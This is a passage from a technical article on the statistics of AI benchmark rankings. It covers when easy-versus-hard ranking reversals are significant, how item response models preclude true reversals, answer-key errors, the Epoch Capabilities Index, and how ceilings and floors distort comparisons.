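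Similar items also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, then n items carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. BIG-Bench Extra Hard has 4,520 questions in 23 tasks, or about 197 per task. With a correlation of just 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 220 independent questions for estimating performance on new tasks. In a comparison of two models, r is the within-group correlation of the differences between their results.

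### Many pairs, and certified ones

Readers of a leaderboard have many chances to find a reversal. The 38 models on ARC Prize's list form 703 pairs. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. Both z values must then exceed about 3.1 for 45 pairs and about 3.8 for 703 pairs, instead of 1.645. The reversal between GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5.5 is not significant after this correction, because its smaller z is 2.1 and the threshold for the 170 untied pairs between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 is about 3.4.

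Picking the most striking pair also exaggerates the size of the effect. Suppose ten equally good models with a 30% pass rate take a 41-item test. On average, the best and worst observed scores will differ by 22 percentage points if the errors are independent, and by 16 if the models' answers have a correlation of 0.5. Both gaps are more than two standard errors of the difference. An analyst can avoid this bias by choosing the pair on one half of the items, then testing it and estimating the leads on the other half.

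van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show how much work it takes to establish the order of very similar models. They began with 32 models on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and 25 models on 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert questions from many fields. Each model attempted each problem at least 128 times on AIME and 192 times on HLE, and the weakest models made 4,096 and 1,024 attempts.

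They then used the pass rates on individual problems to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between every two models. A Bonferroni correction widened the intervals so that all of them would hold at once with 95% confidence, across 496 pairs on AIME and 300 on HLE. A pair counted as certified if its interval excluded zero. The researchers found the longest chain of models in which every neighbouring pair was certified and kept its seven weakest members. Because the intervals hold for all pairs together, choosing the seven afterwards required no further correction.

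This procedure can separate models that look identical in ordinary testing. Llama-3.1 8B scores 0.81% on AIME and Qwen2.5 1.5B scores 0.67%, so Llama ranks higher, even though each model would solve fewer than one of the 60 problems on average in a single run.

To certify a reversal, one would apply the procedure to both versions of a test and look for a pair of models with opposite orders. The results of van Adrichem and colleagues contain such a pair across AIME and HLE. Qwen2.5 32B beats Qwen2.5 1.5B by 13.3% to 0.7% on AIME, a gap of more than 30 standard errors, but loses by 2.43% to 2.62% on HLE, where the procedure certifies their order. Run-to-run noise can hardly explain this. But the intervals treat the problems as fixed, and the lead on HLE is only a third of a question per run, so another set of questions could easily put the 32B model back ahead. The two tests also cover different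 subjects, so they are not easy and hard versions of the same task.

The same researchers found that they could rank weak models with fewer runs by putting part of a worked solution in the prompt, which makes the problems easier and widens the gaps between the models. One run per problem with these hints ranked the seven AIME models about as well as five runs without them. However, the method is of little use for finding reversals because it assumes that the models keep their order when the problems become easier. When the hint was instead a full solution with random words hidden, the AIME models' curves crossed and the method no longer reduced the number of runs needed.

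### Errors in the answer key

Mistakes in the test are another source of error. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. On 12 June it released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The share was similar in the two parts of the benchmark, 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 38% in Tier 4.

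Wrong answer keys don't necessarily change a ranking. If a share e of the keys is wrong, and the models would have solved those problems as often as the others, each expected score falls from p to (1 − e)p. The order stays the same, but every lead shrinks by the same proportion. With 42% of the keys wrong, a 10-point lead becomes 5.8 points, which chance can reverse more easily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections while the rankings stayed similar, as expected from errors of this kind.

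The corrections may not explain the whole rise. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article, puts GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the increase to the corrections. Even if every faulty problem had counted as a failure, a score of 35% on all the problems would mean about 57% on the sound ones. The remaining 15 points must have another source, such as chance, different settings or corrected problems that were easier than the rest.

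Errors can also affect some models more than others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the grading of one Tier 4 problem was repaired in January 2026. Four configurations of GPT-5.2 and one of GPT-5 Pro, all from OpenAI, turned out to have solved it. One problem out of 48 is worth 2 points, enough to reverse two closely ranked models on Tier 4 while leaving Tiers 1–3 unchanged. Technical failures can have a similar effect. Epoch AI marked 6% of Gemini 3 Pro's Tier 4 answers wrong because of repeated connection failures, compared with 3% of its answers on Tiers 1–3.

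### Do any orders on FrontierMath survive?

On the corrected FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro swap places between the tiers. Digital Applied reproduces their scores from a secondary leaderboard, with standard errors.

| Problems | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | Lead | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (285) | 87.7 ± 1.9 | 87.0 ± 2.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Tier 4 (41) | 78.0 ± 6.5 | 87.8 ± 5.2 | Fable 5 by 9.8 | 1.2 |

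Both z values are well below 1.645. The leads are two problems on Tiers 1–3 and four on Tier 4, both below the minimum of five, so a paired test could not establish the reversal either. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* describes the standard GPT-5.5 as well behind Fable 5. Without pairing, even that 13-point gap on Tier 4 is only about 1.5 standard errors.

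A ranking has better support when it stays the same on both parts of the benchmark. On the uncorrected version, GPT-5.4 Pro led Gemini 3 Pro by 50% to 38% on Tiers 1–3 (z of about 2.9) and by 38% to 19% on Tier 4 (z of about 2.1). The Tier 4 lead is less secure than it looks, because three of Gemini's failures there came from connection errors. If Gemini had solved all three problems, z would fall to about 1.3.

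If two models score near 50% and their results aren't paired by problem, a reversal is statistically significant only if one model leads by about 7 points on Tiers 1–3 and the other by about 18 on Tier 4. An 18-point lead on Tier 4 is no longer possible among the best models because they solve nearly all of its problems. LLM Reference lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100%, GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 95%, so the top three are within about two problems of each other.

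## Why a single ability scale rules out true reversals

A true reversal is one that chance cannot explain. It can't occur if an AI model's probability of passing each item depends on a single ability in the way that standard item response models assume. Psychologists developed these statistical models for human exams, and researchers now fit them to AI models' answers to rank the AI models, shorten tests and find faulty questions.

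### The Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest item response model in 1960. It gives the probability that an AI model with ability θ passes an item with difficulty b as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

so the logit of success is θ − b. An AI model with an ability of 2 passes an item of difficulty −1 95.3% of the time and an item of difficulty 3 26.9% of the time. For an AI model with an ability of 1, the figures are 88.1% and 11.9%. The gap between the two is one logit on both items, and it would be one logit on any other item too. Only differences matter here. As *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes, adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 2 means nothing by itself.

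The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, a, which is greater than zero:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises around the item's difficulty. An AI model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty passes 62.2% of the time if a is 0.5, and 88.1% of the time if a is 2. The item with a of 2 therefore separates AI models of similar ability much better.

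The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for guessing:

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four choices, c might be 0.25. Even a very weak AI model then has a more than 25% chance of passing, and a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance instead of 50%.

The one-, two- and three-parameter versions of item response theory are named for the number of parameters they use to describe each test item. All three describe an AI model with only one parameter, its ability, which is why none of them allows a true reversal.

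### The no-reversal argument

The argument has three premises.

1. One ability governs an AI model's chance of passing every item.
2. On every item, the chance of passing rises with ability.
3. Each item has the same curve for all AI models, so two models of equal ability have the same chance of passing it.

Suppose that model A is abler than model B, so that θ_A > θ_B. Write Pⱼ(θ) for the curve of item j. On any set of n items, A's expected score minus B's is

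(1/n) Σ [Pⱼ(θ_A) − Pⱼ(θ_B)]

Every term in the sum is positive, so A has the higher expected score on the easy items, the hard items and any other selection. If the two abilities are equal, the expected scores tie on every set. Both results hold for any positive item weights. If some curves are flat in places, A and B may tie on some sets, but their order cannot reverse.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out this common ordering in the two-parameter model in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. The ordering rules out the opening example, in which model A led on the easy items and trailed on the hard ones. If all items within a level are alike, A's lead in logits on each level is a(θ_A − θ_B), where a is that level's discrimination. The lead can change sign only if one level has a negative discrimination, which the second premise rules out.

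The proof uses two of the three core assumptions of the two-parameter model listed in *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026), unidimensionality (the first premise) and monotonicity (the second). The third, local independence, means that, at a given ability, passing one item makes passing another neither more nor less likely. The proof doesn't need it because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are related. Researchers do need it to estimate abilities in the usual way. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that it justifies multiplying the probabilities of the separate answers to get the probability of all of them together.

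The curves don't have to be logistic or even S-shaped, and they can differ from item to item. Under the three premises, no way of sorting the items into easy and hard can produce a true reversal, even if bad difficulty labels put some items in the wrong group.

The third premise often goes unstated, but Takayama and Shimizu (2026) state it in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They note that using the same item parameters for all AI models presupposes measurement invariance, which means that a test works the same way for every group of test-takers.

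Relaxing the second premise, that every item's pass rate rises with ability, weakens the conclusion. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) places a condition only on the test as a whole. This allows more capable models to fail some individual items more often than less capable ones, so it doesn't guarantee the order on a hard subset.

### Crossing item curves are not reversals

Charts of item response models usually show one curve per item, with ability on the horizontal axis. In the Rasch model these curves never cross, because they have the same shape and differ only in horizontal position. In the two-parameter model, curves for items with different discriminations cross, and a reader can easily mistake this for a reversal between AI models.

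Epoch AI fits curves of this kind to whole benchmarks. For example, its *Methodology* shows the expected scores of AI models at three levels of its capability index on two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

| Capability index | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The curves cross at an ability just above 145. ARC-AGI is the harder benchmark for an AI model at 140, and WeirdML is harder for one at 150. The model at 150 has the higher expected score on both, because the scores in each column rise with ability. Its lead is 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so a single ability scale still allows the gap between two models to vary widely from one benchmark to another.

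The crossing complicates the labels "easy" and "hard", since one test can be harder for one AI model and a second test harder for another, even though both tests rank the two models in the same order.

Another kind of chart has difficulty on the horizontal axis and one curve for each AI model, like METR's curves of success against human completion time. If two curves cross there, the ranking of those two AI models really does reverse. A crossing requires success rates that fall at different speeds for different AI models as difficulty rises, which the Rasch, two-parameter and three-parameter models all exclude.

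### Raw scores and ability estimates can disagree

Even if all three premises hold, the AI model with the higher raw score may get the lower ability estimate. For example, suppose a test has three items of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. If model E passes only the first two items and model F passes only the third, E has the higher raw score but F gets the higher ability estimate.

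| Model | Items passed | Raw score | Weighted score | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | First and second | 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | −0.47 |
| F | Third | 1 | 2 | +0.47 |

The weights come from the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers at a given ability. Let u be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the two-parameter model, the logarithm of the likelihood is

Σ u·a(θ − b) − Σ ln(1 + e^(a(θ − b)))

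The answers affect the estimate only through Σ u·a, the sum of the discriminations of the passed items. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

Σ a·u = Σ a·P(θ)

so the estimated ability is the one at which the expected weighted score equals the observed one. The right-hand side rises with θ, so a higher weighted score always means a higher estimate.

The weights don't depend on difficulty, so if all AI models take the same items, passing a hard item earns no more credit than passing an easy one with the same discrimination. *RankLLM*, by contrast, gives more credit for success on hard questions. In the Rasch model, all the weights are equal, so abilities rank the AI models exactly as raw scores do. In the three-parameter model, the weights also depend on ability, because a weak AI model's pass on a hard item may be a lucky guess.

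Difficulty matters when AI models answer different questions, as in adaptive testing, which gives stronger models harder ones. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models and used those fits to choose questions for six others at various stages of training. They judged a score by how well it predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark meant to measure the same capability. Choosing questions adaptively mainly reduced noise. Replacing accuracy with estimated ability improved the predictions, which is some evidence that the weighting captures something useful beyond the test itself.

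The disagreement between E and F doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns expected scores. At the estimated abilities, F would have the higher expected score on each of the three items. If the premises hold, raw scores and ability estimates should come to rank models in the same order as the number of items grows. A disagreement that persists on a very large test, between AI models that clearly differ in estimated ability, therefore suggests that the premises may not hold.

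### Items that stronger models fail more often

A test question has negative discrimination if more capable AI models answer it correctly less often. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) checked for this in 66 models' answers to 567 MMLU questions. For each question, it calculated the correlation between answering it correctly and the score on all the others. One question had a correlation of 0.84, but others were near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on these questions.

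A wrong answer key is the first cause to suspect, since it penalises the models that know the right answer. Land and Bikel (2026) used this pattern in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* to search for mislabelled items in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Three consist of factual multiple-choice questions, and the other four require a model to choose the best of two or more responses to a prompt. The 114 models tested included six reward models, which developers train to score responses.

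Land and Bikel kept discrimination positive and added a ceiling, d, to the three-parameter model:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The curve rises with ability as usual when d is 1, and falls from c towards zero when d is 0. The researchers first estimated the models' abilities from the items that broadly agreed with the overall ranking, then fitted each item once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. They considered an item suspicious if the falling curve fit the answers better. After they removed ties and items that every generative model answered identically, 19,164 items remained, of which 874 (4.6%) were suspicious.

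GPT-5.4 then checked the labels. It judged 81% of the suspicious items mislabelled or subjective (more than one answer was acceptable), compared with 3% of the rest. With subjective items left out, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled. One item about business etiquette in Japan rewards a response claiming that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model and may share mistakes with the other strong models whose disagreement made the items suspicious. Removing it from the 114 hardly changed the results, but that does not rule out errors common to all of them.

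A suspicious item can have a correct key. Six of the suspicious items came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. Weaker models seem to have answered these almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong answer. If the keys are right, the second premise is false for these questions, and fixing labels would not help. Land and Bikel acknowledge that the models' answers alone are not enough to tell this case from a labelling error.

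Bad labels can also be more common on the hard version of a test. RM-Bench, a preference benchmark, has easy, normal and hard versions. In its chat category, 15% of the easy items, 13% of the normal ones and 32% of the hard ones were suspicious. Its code, mathematics and safety categories show no such increase.

With two responses to choose from, an AI model that picks the better one with probability p is marked correct on a mislabelled item with probability 1 − p. If a share f of the items is mislabelled and they are otherwise like the rest, A's lead becomes

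(1 − 2f)(p_A − p_B)

At f = 0.32, a 20-point lead shrinks to about 7 points, and it reverses only if more than half of the labels are wrong. (On FrontierMath, by contrast, every model normally fails an item whose key is wrong, so such items can't favour the weaker model.) But if both models are nearly perfect on the sound items, a few wrong labels can reverse their order. If A leads by 2 points on the sound items and trails by 30 on the mislabelled ones, the order reverses once more than 2/(2 + 30), or about 6%, of the items are mislabelled.

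*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) removes items on which weaker models score higher, because its method assumes one positive discrimination for all items. This is sensible for mislabelled items, but it also makes reversals less likely to appear. If the removed items are correctly labelled but mislead strong models, removing them hides real reversals.

Land and Bikel also found a possible violation of the third premise in their audit. On the preference benchmarks, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspicious labels, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Either way, an AI model that has learned a test's wrong answers has a different curve on those items from an equally able model that hasn't learned them.

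### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on one scale even if they have never taken the same benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method in a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It has the form of the two-parameter model, with whole benchmarks in place of items:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

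C is the AI model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The benchmarks can share one scale because many models have scores on several of them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the current number at 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary and are set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

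Under the formula, the AI model with the higher index has the higher expected score on every benchmark, so the index cannot reveal a reversal. If a model with a lower index scores higher on some benchmark, the fitting procedure treats the result as noise. The current version has a separate noise parameter for each benchmark. A reversal between the easy and hard questions of a single benchmark is lost before fitting, because the input is the benchmark's average score.

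Ho and colleagues chose to describe each AI model with one number for simplicity, not because they believe it captures everything about the model, and then checked how well it worked. The predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve. They also dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and recalculated how fast the best models were improving. The median was 0.54 units per year on the scale they used then, close to the original estimate of 0.55, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

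These checks support the index as a measure of the general trend, but they provide little evidence about whether two particular AI models keep their order, since the trend could stay the same while many pairs swapped places. In a check closer to the third premise, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks the companies don't report, to see whether developers were optimising for the published ones. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, or about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. But this is an average over models, so it could hide a large gain for one model and none for another.

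The most relevant evidence is the pattern of prediction errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the software advantage in most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general index. Random noise would not give one developer's models an advantage in the same subject year after year, so the first premise fails at least across subjects. Similarly, Hofmann and colleagues fitted a separate ability scale for each of six benchmarks after a single scale for all six gave worse results, although statistical models with several abilities did worse too.

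Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a partial remedy. The method keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each AI model's capability from its results in one domain, such as mathematics or software. Two AI models can then rank in a different order in different domains, but the no-reversal rule still applies within each domain.

Epoch AI also reports an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If this is Spearman's coefficient and scores are roughly normally distributed, about 23% of pairs of AI models change order between two typical benchmarks. Some of these changes are due to chance, and most involve benchmarks on different subjects rather than easy and hard versions of one task. Benchmarks correlate more strongly with the index itself, with a median of 0.90, partly because each benchmark contributes to the index.

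### What follows from a true reversal

If A truly leads on the easy items and trails on the hard ones, at least one of the three premises is false for those models and items. The significance test for reversals therefore also tests the three premises together. It can't identify which one is false, because a second ability, items with falling curves, or items that work differently for the two models could all produce the same scores.

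A reversal may have little to do with capability. Luo and colleagues fitted the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 BIG-Bench Hard questions with an extended Rasch model. It places language models and questions on a two-dimensional map and gives each language model a lower chance of passing questions that are farther away, so two language models can rank differently on different questions. Questions close together on the map often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "A". In a task about humorous edits to names, two variants of the same 7-billion-parameter model passed 109 and 113 of 250 questions. One was about 30 points ahead where the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points ahead where it was C. Luo and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration from about 908,000 possible pairs, so the gaps are probably exaggerated. Still, if the hard version of a test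 had more Cs in its answer key, a preference for a letter could look like a difference in ability.

Two models can keep their order across easy and hard versions even if the premises are false. If success depends on two abilities and A is better at both, A leads on every set of items where either ability helps. The many pairs that keep their order across versions of ARC-AGI therefore fit either a single ability or several abilities that tend to improve together.

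## How ceilings and floors hide or imitate reversals

When performance depends on a single ability, true rankings cannot reverse, but observed scores can still change order near a ceiling or a floor. Suppose two AI models have abilities of 3 and 4 in the Rasch model, and each attempts 100 items at each of three difficulties. The chances in the table assume a single run and independent answers. The last column gives the number of items needed to detect the stronger model's lead with 80% power.

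| Item difficulty | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Weaker model scores higher | Scores tie | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 8% | 8% | 570 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 73.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 66 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 13% | 22% | 1,500 |

The stronger model's lead is always one logit, so its expected score is higher at every difficulty. But in percentage points, the lead is 23 on the middle items, 3 on the easiest and 1 on the hardest. Random variation also shrinks towards both ends of the difficulty range, but more slowly than the lead does. Someone who compared the easiest items with the hardest would see the two models swap places 16% of the time, even though the true ranking never reverses.

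The weaker model fails 2.6 times as many of the easiest items as the stronger model, but the small gap between their scores on those items can also make the two look almost equal.

### Test information

Statisticians use a quantity called information to measure how much an item contributes to an ability estimate. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the AI model's chance of passing. The formula is the squared slope of the item's curve divided by the variance of a single answer. The slope, aP(1 − P), is the rate at which the chance of passing rises with ability, and the variance is P(1 − P). Information is highest when P is one half, which means that the item's difficulty equals the AI model's ability.

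The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of their total information. For an AI model with an ability of 3, 100 Rasch items of difficulty 3 give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2 logits. The standard error is 0.47 with 100 items of difficulty 0 and 1.2 with 100 items of difficulty 8. Reducing it to 0.2 would take about 550 items of difficulty 0 or 3,800 items of difficulty 8.

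The best items for comparing two AI models have a difficulty between the models' abilities. For abilities of 3 and 4, the expected gap in pass rates is widest at a difficulty of 3.5, where the models pass 37.8% and 62.2% of the items.

Items with high discrimination are useful over a narrower range of ability. An item with a discrimination of 2 provides four times as much information at its best point as an item with a discrimination of 1, but about a third less for an AI model whose ability is two units away from the item's difficulty.

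### Which items rank models best in practice

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* used the information formula, with *a* set to 1, to justify keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of agents pass. Information falls to half its maximum at pass rates of about 15% and 85%. The paper selected tasks using results from agents other than those being ranked, then compared the ranking on those tasks with the ranking on the full benchmark. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.910 for the mid-range tasks, 0.894 for the easiest, 0.816 for a random selection and 0.638 for the hardest.

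The hardest tasks did so badly because nearly all the agents failed them. The easiest did well largely because many were also mid-range. The method works poorly where mid-range tasks are scarce. In SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, only four of the 65 tasks fell in the 30–70% range, and the correlation was 0.736.

The study is good evidence about how to reproduce a leaderboard from a subset of tasks, but weaker evidence about reversals. The full ranking includes the selected tasks, and tasks that every agent fails have no effect on it. If the hardest tasks truly ranked agents in a different order, that would appear in the study as a failure of the selection. The low correlation of 0.638 could therefore reflect some real reversals as well as noise near the floor.

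Research on machine translation seems to favour harder items. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) tested several rules for choosing which texts human judges should rate when they cannot rate them all. They used nine language pairs from a 2023 translation contest. Choosing the texts with the lowest average scores from an automatic quality measure ranked the translation systems slightly better than choosing at random, as did choosing the texts on which those scores varied most between systems.

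In *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*, Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches the web for topics that are hard to translate. They report that the texts it finds separate and rank systems better than random texts do. But these texts are hard only by the standards of translation tests. An AI judge scores the quality of each translation out of 100, and a text's difficulty is 100 minus the average score. Difficulty was between 3.6 and 4.7 for the subjects listed from FLORES, a standard translation benchmark, and between 21 and 40 for the five hardest topics from the search. Even on those topics, the average score was at least 60, far above the floor.

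The two sets of results are consistent because their scores start near opposite ends of the range. Translation systems score near the ceiling, so harder texts bring their scores towards the middle. Agents score near the floor on many tasks, and easier tasks bring their scores towards the middle too.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that as AI models improve, only the hardest items still separate them. In their mathematical model, they assume that an item separates the best AI models most sharply when its difficulty matches their ability, but they do not estimate this from data. The assumption also limits their conclusion, because it implies that items far beyond the best models' ability would separate them no better than very easy ones.

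### Saturated benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to that level, the paper calls the benchmark stagnant.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a test with n items, they calculate an error

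E = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n)

and then the index

S = e^(−((s₁ − s₅)/E)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the two scores is small compared with the error. The error is calculated by dividing by √n instead of the n in the usual standard error, which keeps very large tests from getting extremely low index values. Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation. Fourteen of those were at 0.9 or above.

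MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, has a saturation index of 0.92. Its top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so first and fifth place were five problems apart. If the index used n instead of √n, it would be 0.14, which counts as low saturation, but the gap would still be only 1.4 standard errors, too small to be significant. A low index therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can separate its top models.

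The count of 29 depends heavily on this choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used n, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

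The index also measures only how close the top scores are, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, whose makers update its questions regularly, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. If all its items were equally difficult, each would provide about two thirds of the maximum information at that pass rate, compared with 4% at a pass rate of 99%. More items of similar difficulty could therefore separate the top models on LiveBench if their abilities differ, while MATH-500 needs harder items.

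A ceiling can be well below 100%. Zouhar and colleagues allow for this by giving each item a maximum pass rate, which may be below 1 if the item is ambiguous. Wrong answer keys also lower the ceiling. If a fifth of a benchmark's items were faulty, a score of 79% would be close to the ceiling. Readers can't tell this from the scores alone, so someone has to check the items.

Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation on larger tests. This partly reflects how the index is calculated, since having more test items reduces the error. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. They named ARC-AGI as a benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but its first version no longer separates the best models.

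### Floors set by guessing

Guessing sets a floor of about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and makes weak models harder to rank. It reduces the gap between their expected scores, because the weaker model guesses correctly on some items that only the stronger model can solve. It also adds random variation, because lucky guesses differ from run to run.

In the example at the start of this section, the weaker model had a 13% chance of scoring higher on 100 items of difficulty 8. If those items had four options and both models guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, their expected scores would be 25.5% and 26.3%. The weaker model would then score higher about 41% of the time. Subtracting the guessing rate from both scores and rescaling them would not lower that chance, because it would stretch the random variation as much as the gap between them.

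A 25% guessing rate reduces the information an item provides about a model's ability by 40% even when the item's difficulty equals that ability, and by 98% when the item is five logits too hard.

A score below the guessing floor can still be informative. Wu and Lo's question about heat, for example, led small models towards a wrong answer, and random variation around the 25% guessing rate would not explain a large set of such results.

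Guessing can produce a reversal in expected scores if only one model does it. Suppose model A knows the answers to 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, and leaves the rest blank. Model B knows 80% and 5%, and guesses the rest.

| Model | Easy: knows | Easy: score | Hard: knows | Hard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (leaves blanks) | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| B (guesses) | 80% | 85% | 5% | 28.8% |

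Model A knows more at both levels but loses on the hard questions by almost 19 points. Adding more questions would only confirm the reversal, because it comes from a difference in how the models take the test. Giving A a quarter of a point for each blank would raise its scores to 92.5% and 32.5% and put it ahead on both levels. An analyst should therefore check how many questions each model left unanswered before drawing conclusions from a reversal on a hard multiple-choice test.

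### Progress that seems to move to harder tasks

Ceilings and floors can also make progress seem to shift from easy tasks to hard ones over time. Suppose the ability of the best AI model rises by one logit a year, from 0 to 3. Its score on items of difficulty 0 goes from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95%, so it gains 23 points in the first year, 15 in the second and 7 in the third. Its score on items of difficulty 3 goes from 5% to 12%, 27% and 50%, so it gains 7 points, then 15, then 23. In the third year, the score on hard items rises about three times as fast as the score on easy ones, although ability has risen at a constant rate.

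Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, tested whether this explains a pattern in METR's data on AI agents. They sorted METR's tasks into six bands by how long the tasks take people. For each band, they measured how fast success rates rose with the models' release dates, before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. They then fitted a Rasch model and calculated the increases it predicts for the later period. All figures are in percentage points per year.

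| Human time | Before, observed | After, observed | After, predicted | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 | about −2 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 | −14 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 | −7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 | −2 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 | +1 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 | +8 |

Before September 2024, success rose fastest on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes. Afterwards it rose fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, and progress on the shortest tasks stopped. A single rising ability reproduces most of this shift, including which task lengths improved fastest. Meng and colleagues conclude that the shift is mainly an effect of ceilings and floors.

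The fit is far from exact, however. On tasks of over four hours, success rose about 8 points a year faster than predicted. Meng and colleagues also report an extra gain of 9.0 points a year on METR's hard tasks, which is statistically significant. They can't attribute it to the AI models alone, because newer models nearly always ran with newer agent software. When they restricted the longest band to one piece of software used in both periods, only a single later model remained. (They also found an extra gain on hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that uses no agent software.)

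The largest prediction error is for tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, where success rose 14 points a year more slowly than predicted. Meng and colleagues pay less attention to this error, but it is consistent with the one that remains on the longest tasks. Newer models gained less on short tasks and more on very long ones than a single ability can explain. Faulty short tasks that cap the score could explain part of this, as could models continuing to fail some easy tasks while improving on hard ones.

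A comparison of two AI models can be misread in the same way as a trend. In the first example, abilities of 3 and 4 produce a gap of 3 points on easy tasks and 23 on harder ones. A newer model that leads an older one by those amounts may look especially strong on hard tasks, but it does not need a special strength to produce those gaps.

### Telling a ceiling from a real weakness

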